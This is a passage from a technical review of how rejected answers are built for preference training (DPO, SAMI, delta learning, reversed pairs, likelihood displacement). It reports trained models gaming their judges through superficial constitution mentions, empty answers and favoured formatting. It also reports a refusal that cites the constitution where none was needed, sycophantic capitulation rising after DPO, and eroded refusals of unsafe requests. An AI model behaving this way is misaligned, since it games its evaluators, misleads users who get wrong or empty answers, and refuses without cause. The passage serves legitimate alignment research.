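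Xiang and colleagues also tested the unusual second preference by training the copy to give the bad answer y⁻ instead of the ordinary answer y°. The final score fell from 35.0 to 31.8 for Llama 3 and from 43.0 to 38.6 for Qwen2. This is the paper's best evidence that rejected answers should stay close to the model's usual output. On Arena-Hard, however, the full method led plain principles by only about two points, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

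The paper describes the method as needing no external models, but the main experiments used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to write the principles. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote them instead, Llama 3's AlpacaEval score fell by only one point, while Qwen2's fell by 4.4.

### Training on principles and their opposites

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information: Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) also uses opposed principles, but its method, SAMI, does not treat either answer as bad in itself. One language model writes a set of principles and the opposite of each, such as a requirement for concise summaries and one for long ones. Different combinations of these principles form different constitutions.

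For each prompt, the model being trained writes one answer under each of two constitutions. SAMI then calculates how likely each answer is under each constitution. Suppose the log-probabilities are as follows.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution 1 | −40 | −44 |
| Constitution 2 | −43 | −41 |

Each answer should be more likely under its own constitution than under the other. For answer 1, the difference of 3 gives constitution 1 a probability of about 95 per cent. Under each constitution, its own answer should also be more likely than the other answer. For constitution 2, the difference of 2 gives answer 2 a probability of about 88 per cent. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of four such probabilities, about 0.06 here. Liu, Bai and colleagues combined the same four quantities in their score for filtering pairs.

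A lower loss means higher mutual information between answers and constitutions, so it is easier to tell from an answer which constitution it was written under. The trained model should learn to follow whichever principles appear in its prompt. An answer written under the antithesis of a principle is therefore a correct example for that antithesis.

After three rounds, Mistral-7B beat its original version in 66 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and 77 per cent on harmlessness prompts. Against the official instruction-trained version of the same model, it won 54 and 57 per cent. GPT-4 judged responses to 250 prompts of each kind, so each percentage has a standard error of about three points, and the helpfulness lead over the official version could be chance.

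On a summarisation task, the strength of the model that wrote the principles made little difference. After training, Mistral-7B beat its original version in 71 per cent of comparisons when a small model wrote the principles and in 70 per cent when the much stronger Claude Opus wrote them.

SAMI can also reward superficial signs of a constitution. In one example, the trained model refused to give an actor's email address because doing so was outside "the scope of my constitution". Mentioning the constitution makes it easier to identify from the answer but does not improve the answer. Fränken and colleagues also report that training for too long can produce gibberish, so they limited Mistral-7B's training to 12 updates in total over the three rounds.

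### How the constitution sets coverage

These methods all depend on which principles someone writes down. In Constitutional DPO, every rejected text illustrates a fault listed in the constitution. If the principles cover narrative perspective and missing plot points but not clichés, no pair will deliberately contrast a fresh description with a clichéd one. Generating more texts would add examples of the listed faults but would not fill this gap.

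A long list of principles may also be covered unevenly. Constitutional DPO picks the principle that best explains why a text is good, so a principle that is rarely the best explanation receives few pairs. The average is about 125 pairs per principle, but the number could vary widely between principles.

In *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions Technical Report* (2024), Lambert, Schoelkopf and colleagues instructed language models to hold conversations with themselves that would end by breaking one or two principles from a list of 127. When GPT-4 confirmed the violation, a model rewrote the final answer. The rewrite became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one, so this procedure starts with the bad answer instead of the good one.

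Only 25 to 35 per cent of the conversations broke a principle. With DBRX, an open model, the most frequently broken principle, which prohibits carelessness about encouraging illegal or immoral acts, had 843 violations. The least frequently broken, which prohibits threatening humanity, had 87. Principles against hate speech and bigotry were also among the ten with the fewest violations, so a constitution may produce few examples of some serious failures it lists.

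Overlapping principles create another imbalance. The second and third most frequently broken principles for DBRX were almost identical prohibitions on thoughtless, disrespectful or discourteous answers, and together they accounted for 1,336 violations. The dataset gives rudeness extra weight because the list includes it twice. Lambert and colleagues recommend correcting the mix of principles during generation, but they did not train a model to measure the effect.

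Models may generalise beyond the principles they are trained on. In another SAMI experiment, Llama 3-70B was trained on 15 principles for writing summaries, such as using emojis or writing like a pirate, and tested on five new ones. When it reasoned before answering, it beat the original model in 68 per cent of comparisons on the training principles and 67 per cent on the new ones. But the test prompts included the new principles. Constitutional DPO trains a model to behave well without principles in the prompt, so this result does not show that a model trained that way would avoid faults its principles don't cover.

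### Whether prohibitions are easier to learn

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes a theoretical argument that alignment should concentrate on what people reject, because positive preferences and prohibitions have different structures. The paper contains no experiments.

According to Cheng, whether one answer is better than another depends on the user, the purpose and many qualities that affect one another. For example, the right amount of detail depends on how much the user already knows. A comparison loses most of this information, so a model may learn a misleading shortcut, such as agreeing with the user. Prohibitions, by contrast, are separate rules that a judge can check one at a time. Each new prohibition removes some unacceptable answers without readmitting any already excluded, until nearly all the remaining answers are acceptable.

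Cheng also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that one counterexample can refute a general claim but no finite number of confirming cases can prove it. As evidence from language models, Cheng cites research in which penalising only wrong answers matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics. This can work if the model already gives some right answers, because the probability taken from wrong answers may shift to them.

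The answers that a list of prohibitions permits are good only if the list covers nearly all the bad ones, even though adding a prohibition never enlarges the permitted set. Suppose a model gives an acceptable answer 1 per cent of the time, and each prohibition removes half of the remaining unacceptable answers. If the probability of the removed answers spreads proportionally over the rest, ten prohibitions raise the acceptable share to about 91 per cent. But if 5 per cent of the original unacceptable answers break no listed rule, the share can never exceed about 17 per cent.

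Prohibitions also do not require an answer to be useful. An empty answer satisfies all the prohibitions in Cheng's main example, because it contains no malware, invented citations or private data and contradicts no established fact. This is a practical risk, as the model that collapsed into empty answers in Oh and colleagues' experiments shows.

How clearly someone can test a principle matters more than whether it is worded as a prohibition. Many real prohibitions are as hard to define as the corresponding positive preferences. Weaver's list includes the principle that an outline should not be too brief or general, but how much detail is enough depends on the story and the reader. The list of 127 principles includes similarly vague prohibitions on lacking creativity and on being inconvenient. By contrast, a requirement to answer in exactly two bullet points is positive but easy to check.

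Constitutional AI is also a weaker example than Cheng suggests. It relied heavily on positive preferences from both its feedback model and human comparisons for helpfulness, so its success cannot show that prohibitions work better.

Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and recommends prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This narrower claim is more convincing because many faults in these last three areas are easier to identify. But it offers limited support for Constitutional DPO in creative writing, because Cheng excludes many of the qualities that matter there.

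### Rejected answers that fit another prompt

Cheng also treats prohibitions as stable across contexts and counts formatting mistakes among them. But whether a format is wrong depends on what the user requested. For example, an answer with three bullet points may be right for one user but wrong for another who asked for two.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*. They worry that if a model is trained on a coherent answer only as a rejected one, it may learn to avoid that kind of answer even where it fits. Their method therefore labels a corrected answer as better than the failed one for the original prompt, then reverses the preference for a new prompt that describes what the failed answer achieved.

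The researchers started with 2,000 prompts that contain checkable requirements and sampled three answers to each from Qwen3-4B. Of these 6,000, 2,428 met at least half of the requirements but not all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave hints about the mistakes, and Qwen3 used the hints to correct its own answers. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs in which the correction met every requirement. Both answers in each pair came from the model being trained, so the pairs were closer to on-policy than those in Constitutional DPO.

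Gemini then looked for failed answers that would suit another prompt. It excluded answers with factual or logical errors, unsafe content or missing material. The new prompt had to state the requirements the answer did meet, without asking the model to copy the answer. After a final automatic check, 282 reversed pairs remained. Training used both kinds of pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

Three people reviewed each of 200 held-out examples, 100 from Gemini and 100 from Kimi K2.6. They saw only the new prompt and the two answers in random order. The majority agreed with the reversed preference in 99 per cent of cases and found 91 per cent of the prompts natural. This is strong evidence that the labels are correct, though the automatic filters had already removed most of the difficult cases.

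The next table shows the percentage of 146 held-out examples on which the implicit reward ordered the answers correctly. "Mechanical reversal" means changing the broken requirements in the original prompt instead of writing a new prompt to fit the answer.

| Training data | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | 99.3 | 6.8 |
| Corrections, with 282 repeated | 99.3 | 6.8 |
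| Corrections and 282 mechanical reversals | 95.9 | 32.9 |
| Corrections and 282 fitted reversals | 100.0 | 62.3 |

Training on corrections alone made the model less likely to give the failed answer, even for a prompt where that answer was appropriate. Repeating some of the corrections made no difference, so the improvement did not come merely from having more pairs.

The 62.3 per cent figure should be read with care because every implicit reward starts at zero. On the new prompts, the average margin per token was −0.349 after training on corrections alone and 0.011 when the fitted reversals were added. The reversed pairs therefore mainly prevented an unwanted change and did not create a strong preference for the answer that fits. Wang, Lu and colleagues do not claim a complete reversal either.

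They also tested the models on instruction-following benchmarks. Multi-IF consists of conversations in eight languages, with separate scores for each turn. "Mismatched" means the researchers assigned the new prompts to the wrong pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Before training | Corrections only | Mismatched reversals | Mechanical reversals | Fitted reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
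| IFBench | 33.63 | 34.39 | 33.16 | 32.61 | 35.46 |
| IFEval | 87.18 | 87.36 | 88.28 | 88.62 | 90.27 |
| Multi-IF, turn 1 | 85.72 | 87.21 | 87.57 | 86.89 | 87.93 |
| Multi-IF, turn 2 | 78.07 | 75.78 | 77.44 | 77.94 | 79.15 |
| Multi-IF, turn 3 | 69.45 | 66.14 | 68.32 | 69.26 | 70.48 |

The clearest benefit came in later turns, where corrections alone had made the model worse. By the third turn, fitted reversals scored 4.34 points higher than corrections alone. Mismatched reversals, whose prompts did not suit the answers, produced about half of that gain, so part of the benefit may come from weakening the original training signal. The rest appears to come from matching the prompts to the answers.

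Answer length may also have contributed. On IFBench, the average answer grew from 1,584 tokens before training to 5,920 after training on corrections, but only to 2,565 with the fitted reversals. Longer answers can satisfy more requirements by chance while making a conversation harder to follow.

Some of the gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Over three training runs, the average advantage on IFEval was 1.04 points, compared with 2.91 in the main run. Raising the number of reversed pairs from about 20 to 30 per cent of the number of corrections reduced the IFBench score to 32.82, below the untrained model's.

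A separate experiment on calling software tools also suggests that the method preserves abilities more than it improves them. The original model solved 49.7 per cent of the tasks in a customer-service benchmark. Training on corrections reduced this to 40.0 per cent, while adding reversed pairs brought it back to 47.9 per cent.

Reversed pairs could address the ambiguity in the example about Anna. The rejected text would become the chosen one under a prompt where an outside narrator had told the story so far. The model could then no longer reduce its loss on both pairs by always preferring "I", and would have to take the earlier text into account. This would not suit invented facts or abusive remarks, because a different prompt would rarely make them acceptable. Wang, Lu and colleagues started from the model's own failures, so they did not test reversed pairs with deliberately worsened texts.

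## What makes a rejected answer useful

A developer who deliberately writes rejected answers can control how bad they are and how closely they resemble the chosen ones. Researchers disagree about how much either factor matters, and some of the strongest evidence comes from pairs that models produced in other ways.

### Chosen quality against gap size

Pan and colleagues begin with the policy that DPO would reach given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Write π_w(y | x) for the share of chosen answers to prompt x that are y, and π_l(y | x) for the share of rejected ones. If each pair combines independent draws from these two distributions, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

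π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The result does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. An answer gains the most if it is much more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones.

Pan and colleagues infer that the exact mix of rejected answers often matters little. Suppose one kind of bad answer makes up 1 per cent of the chosen answers. Whether it makes up 20 or 40 per cent of the rejected ones, the ratio of its chosen share to its rejected share is far below one, and the policy stops producing it. But the same formula implies that if it makes up only 0.1 per cent of the rejected answers, the ratio is 10 and DPO strongly promotes it. Faults that appear in the chosen answers therefore need to be more common among the rejected ones.

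To test the argument, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They ranked five answers to each prompt with a large reward model and paired answers of different ranks. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two sets of prompts. Before training on these pairs, the model scored 12.7 per cent.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
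|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.9. Improving the chosen answer also widens the reward gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the effects. When they fixed the gap at about 3.5 on the reward model's scale, better chosen answers raised the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0 per cent. When they kept the chosen answers identical, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate only from 31.6 to 33.0 per cent, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4 to 29.2 per cent.

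They also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers while holding the quality of the chosen answers constant. But the chosen answers in the wide-gap datasets scored 1.4 and 0.6 points higher on the reward model's scale, so some of the gain probably came from better chosen answers.

Another of their theorems covers training in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the rejected ones are sampled from the current policy. For small β, DPO is then almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. A policy cannot make all of its typical answers less likely, so the updates from the rejected answers cancel out on average. In the experiment, fine-tuning scored 35.8 per cent on UltraFeedback and this form of DPO scored 37.6 per cent.

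The equivalence has limits. Self-Contrast paired trusted answers with samples from a model already fine-tuned on such answers, and DPO still improved that model considerably. The samples came from a fixed copy of the model, so their effects would no longer cancel once training had changed the policy.

### Pairs in which both answers are weak

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that the difference in quality between a chosen and a rejected answer can be enough for a model to learn from, so answers worse than the model's own can still be useful. The model can then improve beyond the level of the chosen answer, even when fine-tuning on that answer would make the model worse.

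The first test of this idea used a trait that is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

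The formula for the best DPO policy explains how this can happen. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and good answers make up 40 per cent of the reference model's answers, 30 per cent of the chosen answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. At β = 0.1, the exponent in the formula is 10, and the best policy gives good answers about 99 per cent of the time. Real training moves the model in that direction but stops well before it gets there.

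Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general training. For each prompt, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 wrote the chosen answer and the 1.5-billion version wrote the rejected one, with no judge to compare them. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0.

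The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the model it helped train. A stricter test used chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averages 45.8, and rejected answers from a model one-third its size. Training on these pairs still raised the trained model's average to 59.3.

When Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, performance rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also stopped helping much once they were as good as those of the model being trained. Two pairings made that model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones came from either the 14- or the 32-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suggest that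 training had made the model less likely to give rejected answers that were better than its own.

The choice of benchmark may explain part of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues. In their UltraFeedback runs, improving the chosen answers from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but 1.1 on the GSM8K mathematics problems. In the delta learning experiments, AlpacaEval scores also ranged from 15.8 to 36.1 depending on which models wrote the pairs. The quality of the chosen answers may therefore matter more for chat than for the knowledge, mathematics and coding tests that make up most of a broad benchmark average.

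The developers of the Olmo family of open models adopted the method. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), using better models to write the answers didn't help until the developers also widened the gap between the two answers in each pair. They combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by GPT, and found that the two kinds improved different skills. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, count 125,000 pairs of each kind, plus 10,000 multi-turn pairs. In the pairs labelled by size, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answers. Olmo 3 thus kept the large gap and the labelling by model size, but dropped the idea of learning from weak chosen answers.

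### What else the gap teaches

Two models differ in more than quality, and DPO learns from every consistent difference. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature of style predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen answers and p_r of the rejected ones, the accuracy is

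½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the larger model writes every chosen answer and the smaller model writes every rejected one. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent, bullet points alone predict which answer was chosen 75 per cent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change this figure, but drawing answers from many models lowers it, provided bullet points are unrelated to quality, because a model that often uses them will then sometimes write the rejected answer.

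Curci and colleagues compared preference data from single pairs of models with an existing dataset in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. The multi-model data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the data from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points. Generating answers with more models, but without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained.

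This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did about as well when trained on data from a single pair of Qwen models (55.0) as on the original preference data (54.8). The size of the trained model may matter, but the two groups also used different prompts, pairs and benchmarks.

In a more worrying example, Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models answered correctly, then had the user object. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer in 12 per cent of cases before DPO and 32 per cent after it. The rate was 35 per cent after training only on the pairs labelled by model size, and 0.6 per cent when those labels were reversed.

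The training data contained no overt examples of sycophancy. Only 4 per cent of the pairs came from multi-turn conversations, and only 11 of those included a user correcting a fact, none with sycophantic agreement. But the model that wrote the chosen answers gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the one that wrote the rejected answers. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, where a developer checking pairs one at a time would miss it.

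### How far apart the answers should be

Most comparisons of gap size also vary the chosen answers. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by rewriting the prompt to fit the chosen answer. If that answer exceeds a 200-word limit, for example, the new prompt requires at least 200 words. Every chosen answer then meets all of its prompt's requirements, and the gap is the number of requirements on which the two answers differ.

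Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on three sets of 5,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of individual requirements and of whole instructions the model satisfied on SysBench, a test of following system prompts. It also shows the model's accuracy at two turns of the Multi-IF conversations.

| Differing requirements | SysBench, requirements | SysBench, instructions | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Multi-IF, turn 3 |
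|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more (easy) | 83.2 | 69.9 | 76.5 | 61.3 |
| Two (medium) | 82.9 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 59.8 |
| One (hard) | 80.9 | 67.7 | 75.1 | 59.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that easier pairs are consistently better, but the medium set was slightly ahead on whole instructions. Most clearly, pairs differing in a single requirement did worst. They attribute this to the AI judge sometimes misreading a requirement, since one mistake can reverse the ranking of a pair with a gap of one but rarely that of a pair with a gap of three. If so, a wide gap helps by making the label more reliable, and carefully checked pairs would need it less. Their loss function also uses a larger margin for wider gaps, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

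Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, look for the best distribution of rejected answers mathematically. They assume that the chosen answers come from the reference model, which is roughly true when a developer has fine-tuned that model on them. For DPO to arrive at a target policy π*, the rejected answers should then follow

π_l(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_ref(y | x) / π*(y | x))^β

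This is Pan and colleagues' formula solved for the rejected distribution, with π_w equal to π_ref. Rejected answers should come from the reference model's usual range, with extra weight on those the target policy gives less often. The table shows a worked example with three answers.

| Answer | Chosen (reference model) | Target policy | Ideal rejected, β = 1 | Ideal rejected, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
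| Good | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Bad | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

At β = 0.1, the ideal rejected answers are almost indistinguishable from the chosen ones, because a small β greatly magnifies any difference between the two distributions. In a sample of 100 pairs, a developer would expect about 12 bad rejected answers and 10 bad chosen ones, a difference that chance could easily hide. The formula therefore describes the ideal for unlimited data and gives little direct guidance for a real dataset. Using it also requires knowing the target policy. Won and colleagues confirmed that DPO recovers the target in a small artificial problem where they had set both distributions.

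### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Pairs that are too similar carry another risk, since DPO can widen the margin while making both answers less likely.

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers each start with a probability of 0.20, and training moves their log-ratios from 0 and 0 to −1 and −4. The margin grows and the loss falls, but the chosen answer's probability drops to 0.074 and the rejected one's to 0.004. The combined probability of all other answers rises from 0.60 to 0.92, although none of them has been labelled as good or bad.

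According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Pal and colleagues were among those who reported in 2024 that DPO can lose accuracy when the chosen and rejected answers differ by only a few words. Their method, Smaug, adds a loss term that keeps the log-probability of the chosen answer high.

Later that year, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can be harmful. They first trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

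Their explanation concerns the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes while reading an answer. Add up these lists over the whole answer to get h₊ for the chosen answer and h₋ for the rejected one. The similarity score is

h₊ · h₋ − h₊ · h₊

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A DPO update moves the model roughly in the direction h₊ − h₋, and a high score means that this direction points away from h₊ itself. With h₊ = (3, 1) and h₋ = (4, 0), the score is 12 − 10 = 2, so the update tends to make the chosen answer less likely. With h₋ = (1, 3), the score is −4, and the update tends to make it more likely.

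In the refusal experiment, removing high-scoring pairs prevented the damage more effectively than adding a loss term to support the chosen answers. Measures based on shared words were much worse at identifying the harmful pairs. Minimal rewrites like those in Constitutional DPO are therefore at risk, but the number of changed words poorly predicts which ones will cause harm. Self-Contrast's filter, which discards the samples most similar to the trusted answer, may reduce the risk as a side effect.

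*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen answers lose probability on held-out test data as well as on training data, and also attributes this to the similarity of the two answers. In the delta learning experiments, the two harmful pairings of large Qwen models lowered the probabilities of both answers. Won and colleagues interpret displacement more favourably, arguing that it occurs when the preferences concern many qualities at once, which makes the policy spread its probability more widely. In their experiments, learning from such preferences seemed important for following general instructions, while more concentrated preferences helped with factual questions. Whether a fall in the chosen answer's probability is harmful therefore depends on which answers gain probability.

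### Rejected answers the model would rarely write

The DPO loss also treats rare and common mistakes alike. If training makes a mistake ten times less likely, its log-ratio falls by 2.3, which adds 0.23 to the margin at β = 0.1, whatever the mistake's starting probability. Reducing a mistake from 30 per cent of answers to 3 per cent frees 27 percentage points of probability for other answers. Reducing one from 1 in 1,000 answers to 1 in 10,000 improves the loss by the same amount but frees less than a tenth of a point, which users will not notice.

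Xiang and colleagues use this argument to explain why their method keeps rejected answers close to the model's usual output. They expect this to matter most for capable models, which already write good answers and mostly need to learn which of their own habits to drop. Their results do not clearly support this, because with DPO the two models that had only been fine-tuned gained more from the method than the two that were already aligned.

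Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which the average quality of the chosen answers stayed the same. Mixing in 10 per cent of on-policy data, with rejected answers from the model being trained, raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 4.9 points, from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent. Replacing the best available rejected answers with the worst raised it by only 2.9 points. Increasing the share of on-policy data to 20 per cent brought no further gain, and accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by about two points. When the chosen answers were poor, the on-policy data added only 1.9 points. The origin of a rejected answer may matter more than its quality, although Pan and colleagues emphasise the chosen answers.

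Delta learning shows that answers from other models can still be useful. A consistent difference across thousands of off-policy pairs can teach the model a general habit, such as checking a calculation, even if it would never have written any of the rejected answers word for word. Off-policy pairs are much less suited to removing a specific mistake that the model makes often.

### How many labels are wrong

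A rejected answer isn't useful if it is better than the chosen one. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which contains only code, where faults such as syntax errors are easier to recognise.

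In the remaining 20 to 30 per cent of pairs, the reward model disagrees with the original label, and either can be wrong, so not all of these labels are errors. If the reward model errs on 15 per cent of pairs, independently of the original labels, then 75 per cent agreement would mean that about 14 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the reward model and the labels share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, they will agree on some wrong labels and the true share will be higher.

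Djuhera and colleagues used the scores to build a smaller dataset. They kept only pairs with a clear prompt and a chosen answer that scored higher than the rejected one, and removed those whose chosen answer scored low. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this dataset averaged 54.16 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 53.96 for the full Tülu 3 data. The filter had removed too many examples of some tasks, and adding back 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code, raised the average to 56.04. Most of the gain therefore came from restoring the range of tasks rather than from cleaner labels.

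A wide quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers reduces wrong labels without any filtering. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge picks the worse answer 27 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, but only 5 per cent of the time when they differ by 3. This benefit does not require better chosen answers, and it matters most when the judge is weak. Labelling the larger model's answer as the better one seems to work no worse than using a strong judge. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, these labels agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5 per cent of pairs and led to an average score of 63.4, compared with 62.9 when GPT-4o relabelled the pairs.

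### Judges and unfamiliar answers

Exploration makes wrong labels more likely because it produces answers unlike those the judge was trained on. Suppose an unusual answer is 1 point worse than an ordinary one. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on each answer, the judge scores the unusual one higher about 8 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation on the unusual answer is 2 instead, this rises to about 31 per cent. Choosing the highest-scoring of several unusual answers increases the risk further, because the winner is often the one the judge has overrated most.

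The known biases of AI judges could have the same effect. Curci and colleagues add a bias toward certain formatting to the list. When an exploring policy produces answers with a feature the judge favors, those answers will get good labels because of it, and the next round will contain more answers with that feature.

It is unclear how large this problem is in practice. SELM's win rates do not show how often its small judge, PairRM, was wrong about new kinds of answer. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a judge kept rewarding a model that had collapsed into empty answers. That model was trained without an exploration bonus, so a judge can fail badly on strange answers even when the training objective does not encourage them.

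A direct test would group sampled answers by their probability under the reference model, have people compare pairs within each group, and measure how often the judge's choices match theirs. If agreement fell sharply for the least probable answers, a stronger optimism bonus would mainly produce more wrong labels. Tasks with an automatic checker, such as the mathematics problems used to test GEB, avoid most of this difficulty.
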